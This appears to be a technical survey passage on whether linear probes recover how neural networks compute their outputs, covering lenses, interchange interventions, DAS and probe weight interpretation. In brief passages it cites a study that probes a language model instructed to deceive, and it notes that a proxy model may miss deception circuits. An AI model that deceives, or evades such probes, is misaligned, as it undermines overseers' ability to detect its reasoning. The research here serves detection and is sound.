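An alternative, the optimal constant attention (OCA) lens, uses the model's own later layers to turn an earlier layer's activations into scores. It replaces the output of each later attention layer at the last position with a constant vector, and leaves the feed-forward layers, which work on one position at a time, running as normal. Only the constants have to be fitted. In GPT-2-XL, which has 48 layers of 1,600 activations, that is at most about 77,000 numbers, compared with more than 2.5 million for the tuned lens at a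 single layer.

The OCA lens matched the model's output more closely than the tuned lens did. Its loss in GPT-2-XL fell below 0.01 at around layer 35, a level the tuned lens didn't reach even at the last layer. Li and Janson also compared how interventions changed each lens's output and the model's output, measuring how well the sizes of the changes correlated and how similar their directions were. The OCA lens did better on both measures at all layers.

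The OCA lens helps explain why a linear probe might fail, though its success doesn't show that a linear probe would match, because the lens isn't linear. At an early layer of a transformer, the necessary information may not have reached the probed position yet, or it may be there but need more nonlinear processing. The OCA lens stops new information from reaching the position but keeps the nonlinear processing. Its low loss at layer 35 means that nearly all the necessary information had already arrived, so the tuned lens's remaining error there came from steps that its map couldn't reproduce, or from imperfect training. In a network like Catcher, each layer receives everything from the layer before, so missing information can't explain a probe's failure.

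### A linear map built from causal effects

A linear map can also be computed from the network's responses to small changes, without fitting it to the output at all. Gurnee, Sofroniew, Lindsey and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, call their version the Jacobian lens. They calculate how a tiny change in the activations at layer k would change the final activations at the same position and at later ones, then average over positions and 1,000 prompts:

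Jₖ = average of ∂h_final / ∂hₖ.

The lens's predictions are softmax(U · norm(Jₖhₖ)), where norm is the model's final normalisation.

For a single set of scores, the OLS weights equal the average derivative of the scores if the activations follow a multivariate normal distribution and none of them is redundant. This result is known as Stein's lemma. Under these conditions, the best linear predictor also gives the average effect of a small change in the activations.

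With real activations, the OLS slope can be steep even when the average derivative is zero. Suppose the states form two clusters, the score is 0 throughout one and 1 throughout the other, and it jumps somewhere in the empty space between them. Within each cluster, a small change in the activations doesn't change the score, so the average derivative is zero. OLS still fits a steep slope between the clusters and predicts the scores very well. A researcher who nudged the activations along the probe's direction would see no change in the score until a nudge was large enough to reach the jump.

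Gurnee and colleagues' readings often differ from the model's next output. They asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply. While the model was counting, readings from the middle layers gave high ranks to words such as "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. The readings switched to the next token only in the last few layers. Training a map to match the final output does not require it to preserve such intermediate information. According to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), the tuned lens skips intermediate computation even more than the logit lens does.

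The method may not suit every model. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that the logit lens outperformed the method at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. The logit lens already works reasonably well on GPT-2, so a correction has less to improve.

### Early readings that later layers overturn

In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) used the tuned lens to follow the predictions of four language models from layer to layer. At the first layer of Pythia 6.9B, the lens's top token was one of the ten most common tokens in more than 75% of cases, compared with about a third for the final output. Almost 80% of those early top tokens had changed by the last layer. They conclude that the models start with statistical guesses and then refine them.

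The early guesses may come from the lens rather than the network. When the activations contain little information about the next token, a map trained to match the final probabilities does best by giving their average, which favours common tokens. Likewise, if a layer contains no information about action scores that an OLS probe can use, the probe predicts each action's average score and so ranks the same action first in every state. Gupta and colleagues retrained the lens with a thousandth of the usual updates for the most common token, and that token still dominated the early layers. This makes a simple training bias unlikely, but a lens that defaulted to the average would give much the same result.

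Their other experiment doesn't depend on the lens. They took the activations at the answer position while Pythia 6.9B was judging whether a text was positive or negative, and inserted them at the same layer while the model was answering a multiple-choice question. The model still answered A, B, C or D after an insertion at an early layer, but answered "positive" or "negative" after one at a late layer. The change came at about the layer where the tuned lens first ranked all the valid options at the top. So before that layer, the remaining layers could still replace the inserted content with an answer to the multiple-choice question.

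This test works because the transformer's other positions still hold the original question. In Catcher, replacing all the activations in any layer, including the first, with those from another screen produces that other screen's scores, so the same test would not show by which layer the network has determined its action.

The chess engine Leela Chess Zero provides a more direct example with action scores. It normally combines a neural network with a search through possible moves, but the network's policy head can also choose moves without the search. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) describes the network as a 15-layer transformer that treats each of the 64 squares as a token. It computes a logit for each move from the final activations at the square the piece leaves and the square where it lands.

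Jenner and colleagues found that the network looks ahead in difficult puzzles. They took the square the player would move to on the turn after this one and replaced its activations with those from a slightly altered board. At layer 10, this reduced the log-odds of the correct immediate move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%.

In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025, revised 2026), Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek read move scores from every layer of the same network. Leela normalises its activations after each addition, so they adapted the logit lens by setting the later layers' outputs to zero while keeping the later normalisations. They fitted no parameters, so any agreement with the final output did not come from training the lens to match it.

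The scores read from early layers were meaningful. When the layers' policies played one another, their chess rating rose from 351 at the input to 1,082 at layer 10, 1,670 at layer 13 and 2,268 for the full network. But the order of the moves changed a great deal between layers. Its rank correlation with the final ranking (Kendall's τ) was negative in early layers and stayed low until about layer 12. The policies' overall certainty changed little with depth, so the layers were mostly reordering the moves, not just raising the probability of a move that ranked first early on.

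Some of the reordering made the play worse. Sandmann and colleagues collected 8,648 "forgotten puzzles", positions in which an intermediate layer ranked the winning move first but the final output did not. Nearly half of them led to checkmate. In 63% of them, the winning move still ranked first after the last attention step, and the last feed-forward step then displaced it. The training objective doesn't easily explain these errors, because the network learns to imitate the results of a search, and when the researchers ran that search on these positions, it gave the correct move 93% of its visits on average.

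The late layers increasingly favoured safe moves, so Sandmann and colleagues shifted the activations at layer 13 in a direction that reduced the network's response to the opponent's threats. This recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, it raised the share solved from 88.6% to 92.4%, with 519 gained and 129 lost.

The result is good evidence that a preference for safety contributes to the errors, but weaker evidence that the network had computed each solution and then discarded it. The same push also solved 34.4% of the general puzzles that no layer had solved before. Chess puzzles reward aggression, and 87% of the forgotten ones involve a sacrifice, so a general shift towards attacking moves should help even when there was no earlier solution to recover. An intermediate layer could also rank the right move first without having solved the puzzle, because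 early layers favour captures and 78% of the correct moves were captures.

Sandmann and colleagues ran a more specific test on forgotten puzzles that showed signs of look-ahead and in which the network still ranked the correct move first at the penultimate layer. They cut a single attention link that carries information from the player's move after next back to the current move. In 29.9% of these puzzles, the correct move then no longer ranked first, which shows that its early ranking depended on looking ahead. The test doesn't settle whether the same was true of the other puzzles.

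A probe fitted to the final scores can miss a different ranking at the layer it reads, as forgotten puzzles illustrate. Suppose an OLS probe uses layer 13 to predict Leela's final logits and matches them closely. On a forgotten puzzle, it should rank the safe move first, because the final output does, even if the logit lens at the same layer ranks the sacrifice first. Sandmann and colleagues make the same point about the tuned lens, whose training penalises the disagreements that define a forgotten puzzle. The probe can predict the network's choice from layer 13, but that prediction isn't a ranking the network has already made there. The logit lens's ranking isn't the network's choice either, since the remaining layers can overturn it.

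In language models too, a correct answer that can be read from an earlier layer is sometimes missing from the output. When Belrose and colleagues gave three models prompts containing wrong examples, the answers read with the tuned lens were most accurate at an early layer and fell to chance accuracy by the output. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) uses the logit lens to find where models suppress the correct answer when counting characters.

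The layer at which a score becomes readable can also change with the input. Litman (2026), in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, studied Maia-3, a network that imitates human players and takes the player's rating as an input. Litman used the logit lens to find where the score of a move that forks the king and queen, attacking both at once, passed 75% of its final value. As the rating rose from 700 to 2500, that point moved almost steadily deeper, although the weights stayed fixed. A probe at a middle layer of such a network could match the scores well for weak players and poorly for strong ones, and an average over both would hide the difference.

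### Whether architecture makes scores linearly readable

A close match at an early layer would be much less surprising if the network's design forced it to store information linearly. Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) argue in *Why Linear Interpretability Works* that transformers have this constraint. Transformer layers communicate partly through linear maps, including the unembedding matrix at the end and the map that carries information through attention. If a later step reads a feature from the activations h as a fixed weighted sum w·h, the activations in any two contexts that must give the same reading can differ only in directions perpendicular to w. So the information this step uses must lie along the same direction in every context.

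The theorem is sound, but it makes the strong assumption that a linear map can already recover the feature. It therefore explains why such features keep a constant direction, but not why a network would store any particular feature that way. For action scores at the last hidden layer, it adds little to the algebra that already guarantees a match. At earlier layers it doesn't predict a match, because the network computes the final scores from there through attention patterns and feed-forward layers, which are nonlinear.

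A linear probe can do poorly when the network's own readout isn't linear. Saurez and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer to divide whole numbers modulo 97, which means finding the number that, when multiplied by the divisor, leaves a given remainder after division by 97. They replaced the usual linear output step with a small nonlinear network. This nonlinear head got about 95% of held-out problems right, but a linear probe on the same activations got only about 20%.

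The probe was trained to predict the correct answer, but the figures also limit how often it could have agreed with the head. When the head was right, the probe could agree with it only by being right too. Even if the two had agreed on every problem the head got wrong, they would have agreed on at most about 25% of all problems. The network had all the information it needed at that layer and used it successfully, but in a form that the linear probe mostly couldn't read.

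The linear probe succeeded in some training runs, exactly those in which the network arranged the numbers in a circle, which turns addition into rotation. So with a nonlinear head, the same architecture trained on the same task can produce representations that a linear probe reads easily or hardly at all.

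## Matching the scores versus recovering how they are computed

A linear probe computes its scores as a simple weighted sum of the network's activations. A close match between these scores and the network's does not establish that the network computes its own scores with that weighted sum, or something very like it.

Both premises can be true while the conclusion is false. The match shows only that the outputs are close on states like those tested. The probe is simple because the researcher chose to fit a weighted sum, and the same method would have produced a weighted sum for any network. The conclusion follows only if no other calculation gives the same scores on those states, which is usually false.

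### Two features that always agree

Suppose a layer has two activations, h₁ and h₂, which are equal in every state the agent visits. The network scores "left" as 2h₁ and "right" as a constant 1.5, so it does not use h₂. Any weights on h₁ and h₂ that add up to 2 fit the scores for "left" perfectly. OLS with the smallest-weights rule gives 1 and 1, so the probe scores "left" as h₁ + h₂.

| h₁ | h₂ | Network's score for left | Probe's score for left |
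|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The probe's scores match the network's exactly in the top two rows and in every other state the agent visits. But if the researcher starts from h₁ = h₂ = 1 and sets h₂ to zero, the network still scores "left" at 2 and chooses it. The probe's score for "left" falls to 1, below the 1.5 for "right", so the probe chooses "right". Recording more ordinary play would never reveal this difference, because h₁ and h₂ are always equal there.

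The probe correctly predicts the effect of moving the activations along its own direction. If the researcher raises both activations by 0.1, the network's score and the probe's score both rise by 0.2, even though half of the probe's weight is on a unit the network does not use to compute the score. A probe can be intervention-faithful in this sense and still be wrong about how much each unit contributes to the score.

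### Removing a direction

One way to test whether a network uses a direction is to remove it. If v is a direction of length 1, the amount of it in the activations h is v·h, and removing it gives

h′ = h − (v·h)v.

The researcher then runs the rest of the network on h′. Some versions set the component to its average instead of zero, as Belrose and colleagues did when they tested the tuned lens.

In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues removed properties such as part of speech from the representations of the language model BERT and measured the effect on its word predictions. How well a probe could predict a property did not correlate with how much removing that property affected the word predictions.

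Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, applied removal to the parts of a single probe. The probe reads whether a statement is true from the activations of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a language model that was instructed to deceive and had to answer "True" or "False". They used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few features from a large learned set. They ranked the features by how closely each one's direction aligned with the probe, and separately by how sensitive the model's answer was to each one. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings.

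Removing 16 features that ranked highly on both lists changed the model's answer for 13% of statements. Removing 16 that ranked highly only for the probe changed it for 6%, and removing 16 random features changed it for 1%. The features that ranked highly only for the probe affected the probe's output about five times as much as the shared ones did.

The comparison favours the shared features, because Tiwari and colleagues chose them partly for their influence on the answer. When they ranked the features on half the statements and tested on the other half, the gap narrowed to 12% against 8.5%. They avoided this problem in another test by selecting 16 features without using the model's answers, based on both how closely each feature aligned with the probe and how active it was. Removing these features changed 17.6% of the answers. So the probe contained useful information about what the model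 relies on, but the size of its weights alone was a poor guide. Converting a probe's weights into activation patterns also combines the weights with how the activations vary.

A direction can also strongly affect a network's output while being hard to read. In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026), one direction in the model Qwen3-VL-8B had a far stronger effect on the output than any of 100 random directions. Yet it distinguished navigation problems from Boolean logic problems only 54% of the time, while random directions averaged 82.5%, so a search for the most readable direction would have missed it.

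### Interchanging values and learning a direction

Removing a component can leave the network with a value it never normally has. An interchange instead copies the component from another input. If the network is processing a base state and the researcher copies from a source state, the new activations are

h′ = h_base + (v·h_source − v·h_base)v.

Everything at right angles to v stays the same. If v carries the score for "left", the network should now give "left" the score it has in the source state.

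Distributed Alignment Search (DAS) learns v from such interchanges. The researcher specifies what the network should output after each one, and gradient descent adjusts v to bring the actual outputs as close to that as possible, while the network's weights stay frozen. DAS therefore selects a direction only by how well interchanges along it produce the specified outputs, whereas a probe's direction is selected by how well it predicts the target.

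Researchers usually measure success by interchange intervention accuracy, the share of interchanges after which the network's output matches the proposed algorithm's prediction. According to *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), a perfect score for every variable in the algorithm means that all possible interventions have the same effect in the algorithm and the network. In practice, researchers compute the score only on the interventions they have tried.

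A perfect score can also leave further structure undiscovered. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023), which introduced DAS, reports perfect alignments in small networks for two variables, one recording whether two things were equal and the other whether one word's meaning entailed another's. The representation of entailment split into representations of the individual words, but the representation of equality did not.

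In the two-feature example, exactly two directions pass every interchange between visited states: h₁ alone, and h₁ and h₂ in equal parts, which is the probe's direction. DAS could converge to either. A researcher has to change h₁ and h₂ separately to find out which the network reads.

DAS would also be much less informative if it could learn any transformation of the activations, not only a linear one. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that, under fairly weak assumptions, an unrestricted transformation can align any network with any algorithm. They reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on a language task using language models with random weights. Interchange results therefore support a claim about mechanism only if we also assume something about how the network stores information.

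### When an intervention misleads

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show that a linear direction can also pass an interchange test for the wrong reason. Their simplest example is a network that copies its input x to its output through three hidden units:

(h₁, h₂, h₃) = (x, 0, x)

output = 2h₂ + h₃

The third unit normally carries the signal. The first varies with the input but isn't connected to the output, and the second could affect the output but is always zero. If we interchange the direction that combines the first two units equally from an input of 5 into an input of 1, the hidden units change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The interchange works perfectly although it doesn't change the third unit. The difference in the first unit set the size of the change, which made the second unit nonzero.

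Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small. The model had to finish a sentence in which Mary and John go to a store and John gives milk to someone, so the right answer is "Mary". They used DAS to look for a direction that encodes the order of the two names. The table gives the average reduction in the model's preference for the right name over the wrong one (more than 100% means the preference reversed) and the share of answers that changed.

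| What they interchanged | Reduction in preference | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| All of one feed-forward layer's hidden units | −8% | 0.0% |
| A DAS direction in those units | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| A DAS direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Swapping activations along one direction in the feed-forward layer had a clear effect, even though swapping the whole layer's activations did not. Most of that effect depended on a part of the direction with no connection to the output. The residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds, didn't have this problem. Makelov and colleagues recommend searching there and checking the result with other kinds of evidence.

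Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". In the three-unit network, they apply the same check to the third unit, which everyone agrees carries the signal. Without its disconnected part, the interchange from 5 into 1 gives an output of only 1.8, so the check would reject the correct answer too. They also regard a change in 4.2% of answers as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components often share a task, so one component can matter even if it doesn't change the answer on its own.

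Wu and colleagues are right that the check can't identify misleading directions automatically. But Makelov and colleagues also found misleading directions after replacing the feed-forward layer's weights with random numbers, so a successful interchange isn't enough to show that training created a mechanism there. Wu and colleagues add that DAS, like any fitted model, needs to be tested on examples it didn't learn from. In a second experiment by Makelov and colleagues, on factual recall, DAS learned a direction from a single pair of facts and was tested on the same pair.

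Emneby and colleagues respond to the warning by copying only values from real prompts into their language model's activations. This prevents extreme values along the direction, but it doesn't prevent combinations of values that never occur. In the three-unit network, the values 5 and 1 also came from real inputs, yet the combination (3, 2, 1) never occurs because the second unit is always zero in normal operation.

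Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, prove that this is a general problem. Suppose the natural activations fill a circle of radius r around the origin. Taking the first coordinate from (r, 0) and the second from (0, r) gives (r, r), which is outside the circle, about 1.41r from the origin. The only shapes that avoid this are boxes aligned with the coordinate axes.

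Whether an unnatural combination is a problem depends on the claim. In the two-feature example, setting h₂ to zero creates a state that never occurs, but that is the only way to learn that the network ignores h₂. Grant and colleagues also construct a small network in which an intervention changes the decision only by activating a rectified unit that is inactive for every natural input. The result would seem to confirm a mechanism that the network never uses. They suggest checking for newly active units, reporting how far the altered activations lie from natural ones, and repeating the intervention in different contexts. A penalty during DAS training can keep the altered activations closer to natural ones, but Grant and colleagues warn that this only reduces the risk.

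### Why OLS gives large weights to quiet directions

Emneby and colleagues used interventions to compare OLS, ridge and DAS on the same activations. In their theory, the fit separates into one small problem for each principal direction v of the activations, and the weight is

w = cov(v, f) / (σᵥ² + λ/n).

Here f is the target, and cov(v, f) is the covariance between f and the activations' component along v in the recorded data. The variance of that component is σᵥ², the number of examples is n, and the ridge penalty is λ. Setting λ = 0 gives OLS.

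A direction unrelated to the target still has a small covariance with it by chance, typically about σᵥσ_f/√n, where σ_f is the target's standard deviation. Dividing by σᵥ² gives a typical OLS weight of

σ_f / (σᵥ√n),

which grows without limit as the direction becomes quieter, meaning that the activations vary less along it.

With 10,000 examples and a target whose standard deviation is 1, an irrelevant direction gets a weight of about 0.01 if its standard deviation is 1, and about 10 if its standard deviation is 0.001. Either direction adds only 0.01 to a typical prediction, so neither harms the fit much. But if the direction that matters has a standard deviation of 1 and a weight of 0.9, the irrelevant direction with the smaller standard deviation accounts for over 99% of the squared weight. An interchange along the probe's direction would then move the component that matters by less than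 1% of the difference between the two inputs.

Ridge prevents this by adding λ/n to the divisor. With λ = 100, the weight on the quiet direction falls from about 10 to 0.001, while the weight on the loud irrelevant direction stays close to 0.01. A direction with no covariance with the target gets no weight, however loud it is.

### Belief states and birth years

Emneby and colleagues' first test used a small transformer trained to predict the symbols from an artificial process with three hidden states. To predict well, it has to track the probability of each hidden state given the symbols so far, called a belief. The probes read this belief from the activations at the final layer normalisation. The data contained every possible sequence of one to eight symbols, weighted by its probability, so there was no sampling noise.

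Each intervention made the smallest change to the activations that would move the probe's reading to a chosen belief. The intervention loss is the average squared error between the network's next-symbol predictions after this change and the correct predictions for that belief.

The second test used Llama-2-7B and people's birth years. The prompt gave a person's name and the words "was born in 19", so the next digit the model predicted was the decade. Emneby and colleagues fitted probes to the activations at the last token of the name, then swapped the components along each probe's direction between people. For example, the activation for someone born in the 1920s might receive the component from someone born in the 1980s. The intervention loss was the squared difference between the model's expected decade and the actual birth decade of the person who supplied the component.

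They fitted ridge probes with a range of penalties and kept the one with the lowest intervention loss. The probe loss in the table is the mean squared error in predicting the belief or the birth year, with birth years rescaled to a variance of 1. The angle is measured from the DAS direction, or from the DAS plane for the belief, which has two degrees of freedom.

| Target | Method | Probe loss | Intervention loss | Variance along direction | Angle to DAS |
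|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief | OLS | 0.0000946 | 0.214 | 0.0000000116 | 89.8° |
| Belief | Ridge | 0.00399 | 0.00195 | 5.10 | 28.9° |
| Belief | DAS | 0.00321 | 0.00188 | 9.72 | 0° |
| Birth year | OLS | 0.0671 | 13.7 | 0.021 | 84.7° |
| Birth year | Ridge | 0.251 | 7.07 | 3.83 | 26.3° |
| Birth year | DAS | 0.689 | 6.42 | 8.28 | 0° |

OLS predicted both targets best, but intervening on the directions it found had almost no effect on either network's output. For birth years, the intervention loss was 13.7, the same as without any intervention. DAS showed the opposite pattern. A linear readout of its birth-year direction explained only about 31% of the variance, against 93% for OLS, but interchanging that direction roughly halved the intervention loss. Ridge ended up close to DAS, although it was fit only to the target and used interventions only to choose the penalty.

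Testing the probes on new data would have revealed the problem in only one of the two networks. When Emneby and colleagues held out a fifth of the birth-year data, the OLS loss rose from 0.05 on the fitted examples to 0.38 on the new ones, while the ridge loss stayed at about 0.28. For the belief, OLS had a held-out loss of 0.00043, less than a tenth of ridge's 0.0049, but its direction still had no effect on the network. A probe can therefore fit held-out data closely while pointing in a direction the network doesn't use.

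Sampling noise in the main experiment can't explain the belief result either, because the data were complete. A single direction held 91.5% of the OLS probe's squared weight, though its variance was only about 10⁻¹⁸. That is a standard deviation of about a billionth, small enough that rounding in the network's arithmetic might account for the variation. Emneby and colleagues don't identify the source of the covariance and show only that OLS inflates it. They also used DAS to search among the directions with the largest OLS weights, in case several that did nothing alone had an effect together, but found none that worked.

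Their theory shows why an OLS probe can fail but doesn't prove that a ridge probe will succeed. Even the best directions gave only partial control, the language-model results come from one model, and the analysis doesn't cover probes that predict categories. The ridge results may also look slightly better than they should, because the researchers chose the penalty using the same data on which they reported the intervention loss. But they tried only about a dozen penalties, so this could hardly explain a hundredfold difference for the belief.

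### Whether the problem affects action scores

Emneby and colleagues' targets were facts about a process and about people, not scores computed by the network. The following answer for action scores is derived from their formula, not taken from a reported experiment.

Write an action's score as

y = u·h + c + r,

where u·h + c is the best linear fit over all the states the researcher could have sampled, and r is what that fit leaves unexplained. Substituting this into the formula for the OLS weight on a principal direction v gives

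w = uᵥ + cov(v, r)/σᵥ²,

where uᵥ is the best fit's weight on v. The last term is the error from having a limited sample. If the states are independent, its typical size is

σᵣ / (σᵥ√n), with σᵣ = σ_y√(1 − R²),

where σ_y is the standard deviation of the scores and R² belongs to the best linear fit. The inflation therefore depends on the part of the scores that no linear map can explain, not on their whole spread.

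If the native head is linear in the probed layer, r and the error are both zero, even for a direction along which the activations vary very little. The probe then correctly predicts the effect of every intervention on that layer, as long as no feature is redundant or nearly redundant.

At an earlier layer, r is usually not zero and the inflation can return. With 10,000 states, scores with a standard deviation of 1, and a direction with a standard deviation of 0.001, the typical error in that direction's weight is 5 if R² is 0.75 and 1 if R² is 0.99. Even an error of 1 could be larger than every weight that matters. Using 100 times as many states reduces the error only tenfold, and neighbouring frames of a game add less information than independent states would.

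The problem can return in a second way, which neither more data nor a better R² rules out. Suppose the network's score is max(0, h₁), and a second unit, which the later layers ignore, happens to carry 0.001 × max(0, h₁). OLS gives that unit a weight of 1,000 and h₁ a weight of 0. The match is perfect in every visited state, and no other weights achieve it, yet changing the second unit doesn't change the score. The best linear fit is misleading here because it relies on a faint copy of the output of a nonlinear step that a linear probe can't perform.

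These results favour OLS at a layer with a linear head, where it recovers the network's weights and ridge distorts them. At earlier layers, it makes sense to fit ridge probes with several penalties, choose between them by intervention, and report the result on pairs of states not used in the choice. Testing by intervention is easier for action scores than for facts, because the frozen network supplies the correct answer. The researcher changes the activations, runs the native head, and compares the change in its scores with the change the probe predicted.

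### Prediction, attribution and mechanism

In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) study when a language model whose internals are open to study can stand in for one whose internals are not. They distinguish several ways one model can match another. Prediction fidelity means the two models give similar outputs. Attribution fidelity means their outputs change in similar ways when the researcher removes part of the input. Mechanistic fidelity means their internal activity responds in similar ways to the same removals.

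One study compared 11 models on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. It recorded each model's log-odds of "yes" over "no" as the prediction, then deleted one sentence at a time and recorded the change as that sentence's attribution. Agreement between each pair of models was measured by r², the squared correlation. The median was 0.718 for predictions and 0.451 for attributions. When single words were deleted instead of sentences, agreement on attributions fell to 0.168.

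Part of this gap comes from pooling the questions. Two models that both separate the "yes" questions from the "no" questions will have correlated outputs even if they agree on little else. Among questions whose correct answer was yes, the medians were 0.498 for predictions and 0.428 for attributions, compared with 0.407 and 0.429 among those whose answer was no. When both models answered correctly, attributions agreed much better than predictions did. Agreement on outputs is therefore different from agreement on reasons, and neither is always harder to achieve.

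Similar internals didn't guarantee similar attributions either. Average attention to each part of the text was similar across the open models (median r² of 0.904), yet one model's attention explained only about 0.2% of the variance in another's attributions. The size of the models' internal response to a deletion was also similar (0.843), but its direction relative to the readout, which determines whether the answer moves towards yes or no, was much less so (0.201).

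A probe differs from these stand-ins because it reads the network's own activations. When a researcher erases the ball from a Catcher screen, the change passes through the same early layers before reaching the probe and the native head. If the probe predicts the head's scores accurately on both the original and the altered screen, it must also predict the difference between those scores accurately.

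A high R² on ordinary screens doesn't ensure that the probe accurately estimates how erasing an object changes the score. Suppose the scores have a standard deviation of 10 and the probe's errors have a standard deviation of 1, so R² is 0.99. If erasing an object typically changes the score by 1, and the errors on the original and altered screens are independent, the error in the estimated change is typically 1.4, which is larger than the change itself. Attribution fidelity therefore has to be tested separately. Altered screens may also be unlike any in the data used to fit the probe.

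The two-feature probe would pass that test without recovering how the network computes the score. As long as every change to the screen moves h₁ and h₂ together, the probe predicts the effect on the score perfectly. Its predictions fail only when someone changes the activations directly.

### The proxy fidelity problem

*Understanding AI from the Inside* describes the same difficulty for interpretable stand-ins in general and calls it the proxy fidelity problem. Researchers often study a simpler model, such as a sparse autoencoder, that reproduces a network's activations or behaviour. Because two networks can produce the same output by different algorithms, the simpler model may contain features or steps that the original lacks, or lack some that the original has. In the survey's example, researchers who search the proxy for circuits that produce deception and find none cannot conclude that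 the original network has none.

The survey suggests two remedies. One is to train and test proxies with interchange interventions, so that changing a variable in the proxy has the same effect as changing the matching part of the original. The other would be a theorem that uses how well the proxy reproduces the original to limit how different their internal computations can be. Such a theorem would need assumptions beyond the quality of the match, because weights of 1,000 and −998 also fit the two-feature data perfectly, yet when both activations start at 1, that probe's response to setting h₂ to zero is wrong by 998.

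### When a prediction is enough

For some purposes, a probe only needs to match the scores, not show how the network computes them. A researcher may want to predict the network's next action, flag states where two actions are nearly tied, or estimate the scores from an early layer without running the rest of the network. A close match on suitable held-out states is the right evidence for all of these uses, and interventions add little.

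The best method can depend on whether the goal is prediction or intervention. In Emneby and colleagues' small transformer, the OLS probe was by far the best at predicting the belief on held-out sequences, but intervening along its direction had no effect. Ridge was less accurate but found a direction that worked under intervention. OLS was therefore the better choice for someone who only wanted to read the belief. For birth years, ridge was better at both prediction and intervention.

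Chlenski and colleagues used the open model Qwen 2.5-14B to guess which sentence of a passage most influenced GPT-4o's answer. On the third of prompts where a single sentence most strongly supported Qwen's answer, Qwen picked the right sentence 82% of the time, compared with 29% for chance and 63% for counting shared words. On the remaining prompts, Qwen was right 47% of the time. Knowing when Qwen works makes it a useful, if imperfect, stand-in for GPT-4o, even though the two models may reach their answers differently.

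A linear probe can be a good summary in the same way. "The score for left rises by 2 when both features rise by 1" is true of the two-feature network throughout ordinary play, and it is shorter than a description of the layers that produce those features. It would stop being reliable if h₁ and h₂ ever differed, so a researcher can check whether they stay equal in new states.

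## What the probe's weights and labels can be taken to mean

A close match is enough for someone who only wants predictions, but it doesn't by itself justify two ways that many researchers interpret the probe. They treat the units with the largest weights as the ones that matter, and they give the output a name, such as "the value of moving right".

### Large weights on units that carry no signal

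The problem with weights is familiar in brain imaging, where researchers fit linear decoders to many sensors at once to predict what a person sees or chooses. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2014) gives an example in which the decoder puts its larger weight on a channel that doesn't contain the signal.

The same thing can happen with two units in a network like Catcher's. Let s be how far the ball is to the right of the paddle, and let n be a flicker in the screen's brightness that has nothing to do with the game. They vary independently, s with a variance of 1 and n with a variance of 4. The units carry

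h₁ = s + n

h₂ = n/2

Suppose the score for "right" is s. OLS then gives weights of 1 and −2, because h₁ − 2h₂ = s. The weight on h₂, which carries only flicker, is twice as large in magnitude as the weight on h₁, which carries the ball's position. On its own, h₁ explains only 20% of the variance in the score, because most of its variation is flicker. The larger weight on h₂ is correct because subtracting 2h₂ cancels that flicker and makes the match perfect.

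Rescaling the units to the same spread hardly helps. The weights become 2.24 and −2, so h₂, the flicker unit, still looks almost as important as h₁. The problem comes from the noise that the units share. If h₂ carried a separate flicker that didn't affect h₁, the weight on h₂ would be zero.

In *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* (2026), Yadav, Romero and colleagues recorded magnetic fields from the brains of 28 people who were choosing between pictures that paid out at different rates. They fitted decoders to distinguish choices that explored a new option from choices that exploited a familiar one. Because a decoder can give weight to a brain area only because that helps cancel noise, they converted the weights into activation patterns before comparing areas, using a method that Haufe and colleagues had proposed.

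### From weights to activation patterns

For a single score, the conversion is

a = Cov(h) w / Var(ŷ),

where Cov(h) is the covariance matrix of the activations, w is the probe's list of weights, and Var(ŷ) is the variance of its output. In the example, h₁ has a variance of 5, h₂ has a variance of 1, and their covariance is 2. The entry for h₁ is 5 × 1 + 2 × (−2) = 1, and the entry for h₂ is 2 × 1 + 1 × (−2) = 0. The output has a variance of 1, so the pattern is 1 for h₁ and 0 for h₂.

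Each entry of the pattern is the slope of a line that predicts a unit's activation from the probe's output. In states where the output is 1 higher, on average h₁ is 1 higher and h₂ is the same. The pattern shows how activations differ between high-scoring and low-scoring states.

With several actions the formula becomes A = Cov(h) W Cov(ŷ)⁻¹, and each column shows the change in h associated with a change in one action's score, with the other scores held fixed. In Catcher the scores for left and right are close to mirror images, so one rarely changes without the other, and the inverse is unstable. Converting the weights for the difference between two actions' scores is safer. Taking the difference also removes the state's value, which all the Q-values share and which would dominate a pattern computed for one action at a time.

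If the probe is fit by ordinary least squares, its errors are uncorrelated with the activations, so Cov(h)w equals the covariance between the activations and the network's actual scores. A researcher could get the same pattern, apart from its overall scale, by measuring each unit's covariance with the score, without fitting a probe.

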